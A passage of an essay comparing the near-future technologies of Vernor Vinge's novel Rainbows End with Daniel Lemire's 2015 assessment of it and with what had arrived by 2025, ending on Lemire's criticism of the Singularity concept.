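Vinge also described the near future in his 2006 novel *Rainbows End*, set in 2025. Its main character recovers from Alzheimer's disease and has to learn to live in a world that changed while he was ill. In September 2015, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire compared the book with the technology of the day in *Revisiting Vernor Vinge´s “predictions” for 2025* and thought Vinge had done well.

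Lemire was grading ten years early, so many of his verdicts were forecasts too. He thought that small earnings from casual online work were almost certainly coming true, and that self-driving cars and delivery drones were coming. He considered Vinge too pessimistic about scanning books, because Google planned to finish most of it by 2020. But he saw nothing close to the augmented reality that almost everyone in the novel uses, and that lets people seem to attend a distant meeting. He couldn't say whether a cure for Alzheimer's would arrive in time.

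Now that 2025 has passed, a generous grader can give the novel a good mark. Many people earn money through apps, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and drones deliver some parcels. A strict grader will object that most people have never used a driverless taxi or received anything by drone. Both should agree that doctors still can't cure Alzheimer's, that plenty of people still own a PC, which hardly anyone does in the novel, and that augmented reality is far from universal.

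Novelists don't have to describe the most likely future, so it would be unfair to treat every gadget in *Rainbows End* as a forecast. But its augmented reality is relevant because it is the closest thing in the book to the intimate interface that Vinge wanted. Lemire thought it was probably the most disruptive technology in the novel, since people who could use it would leave everyone else behind. It would have coupled people much more closely to computers, but it did not arrive. The parts of Vinge's 2025 that did arrive mostly move people and parcels or help people find work.

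Lemire was less interested in Vinge's date for the Singularity. In 2015 he criticized the concept as so poorly defined that anyone could claim it was already under way. In 2026 Sam Altman made much the same claim in earnest.
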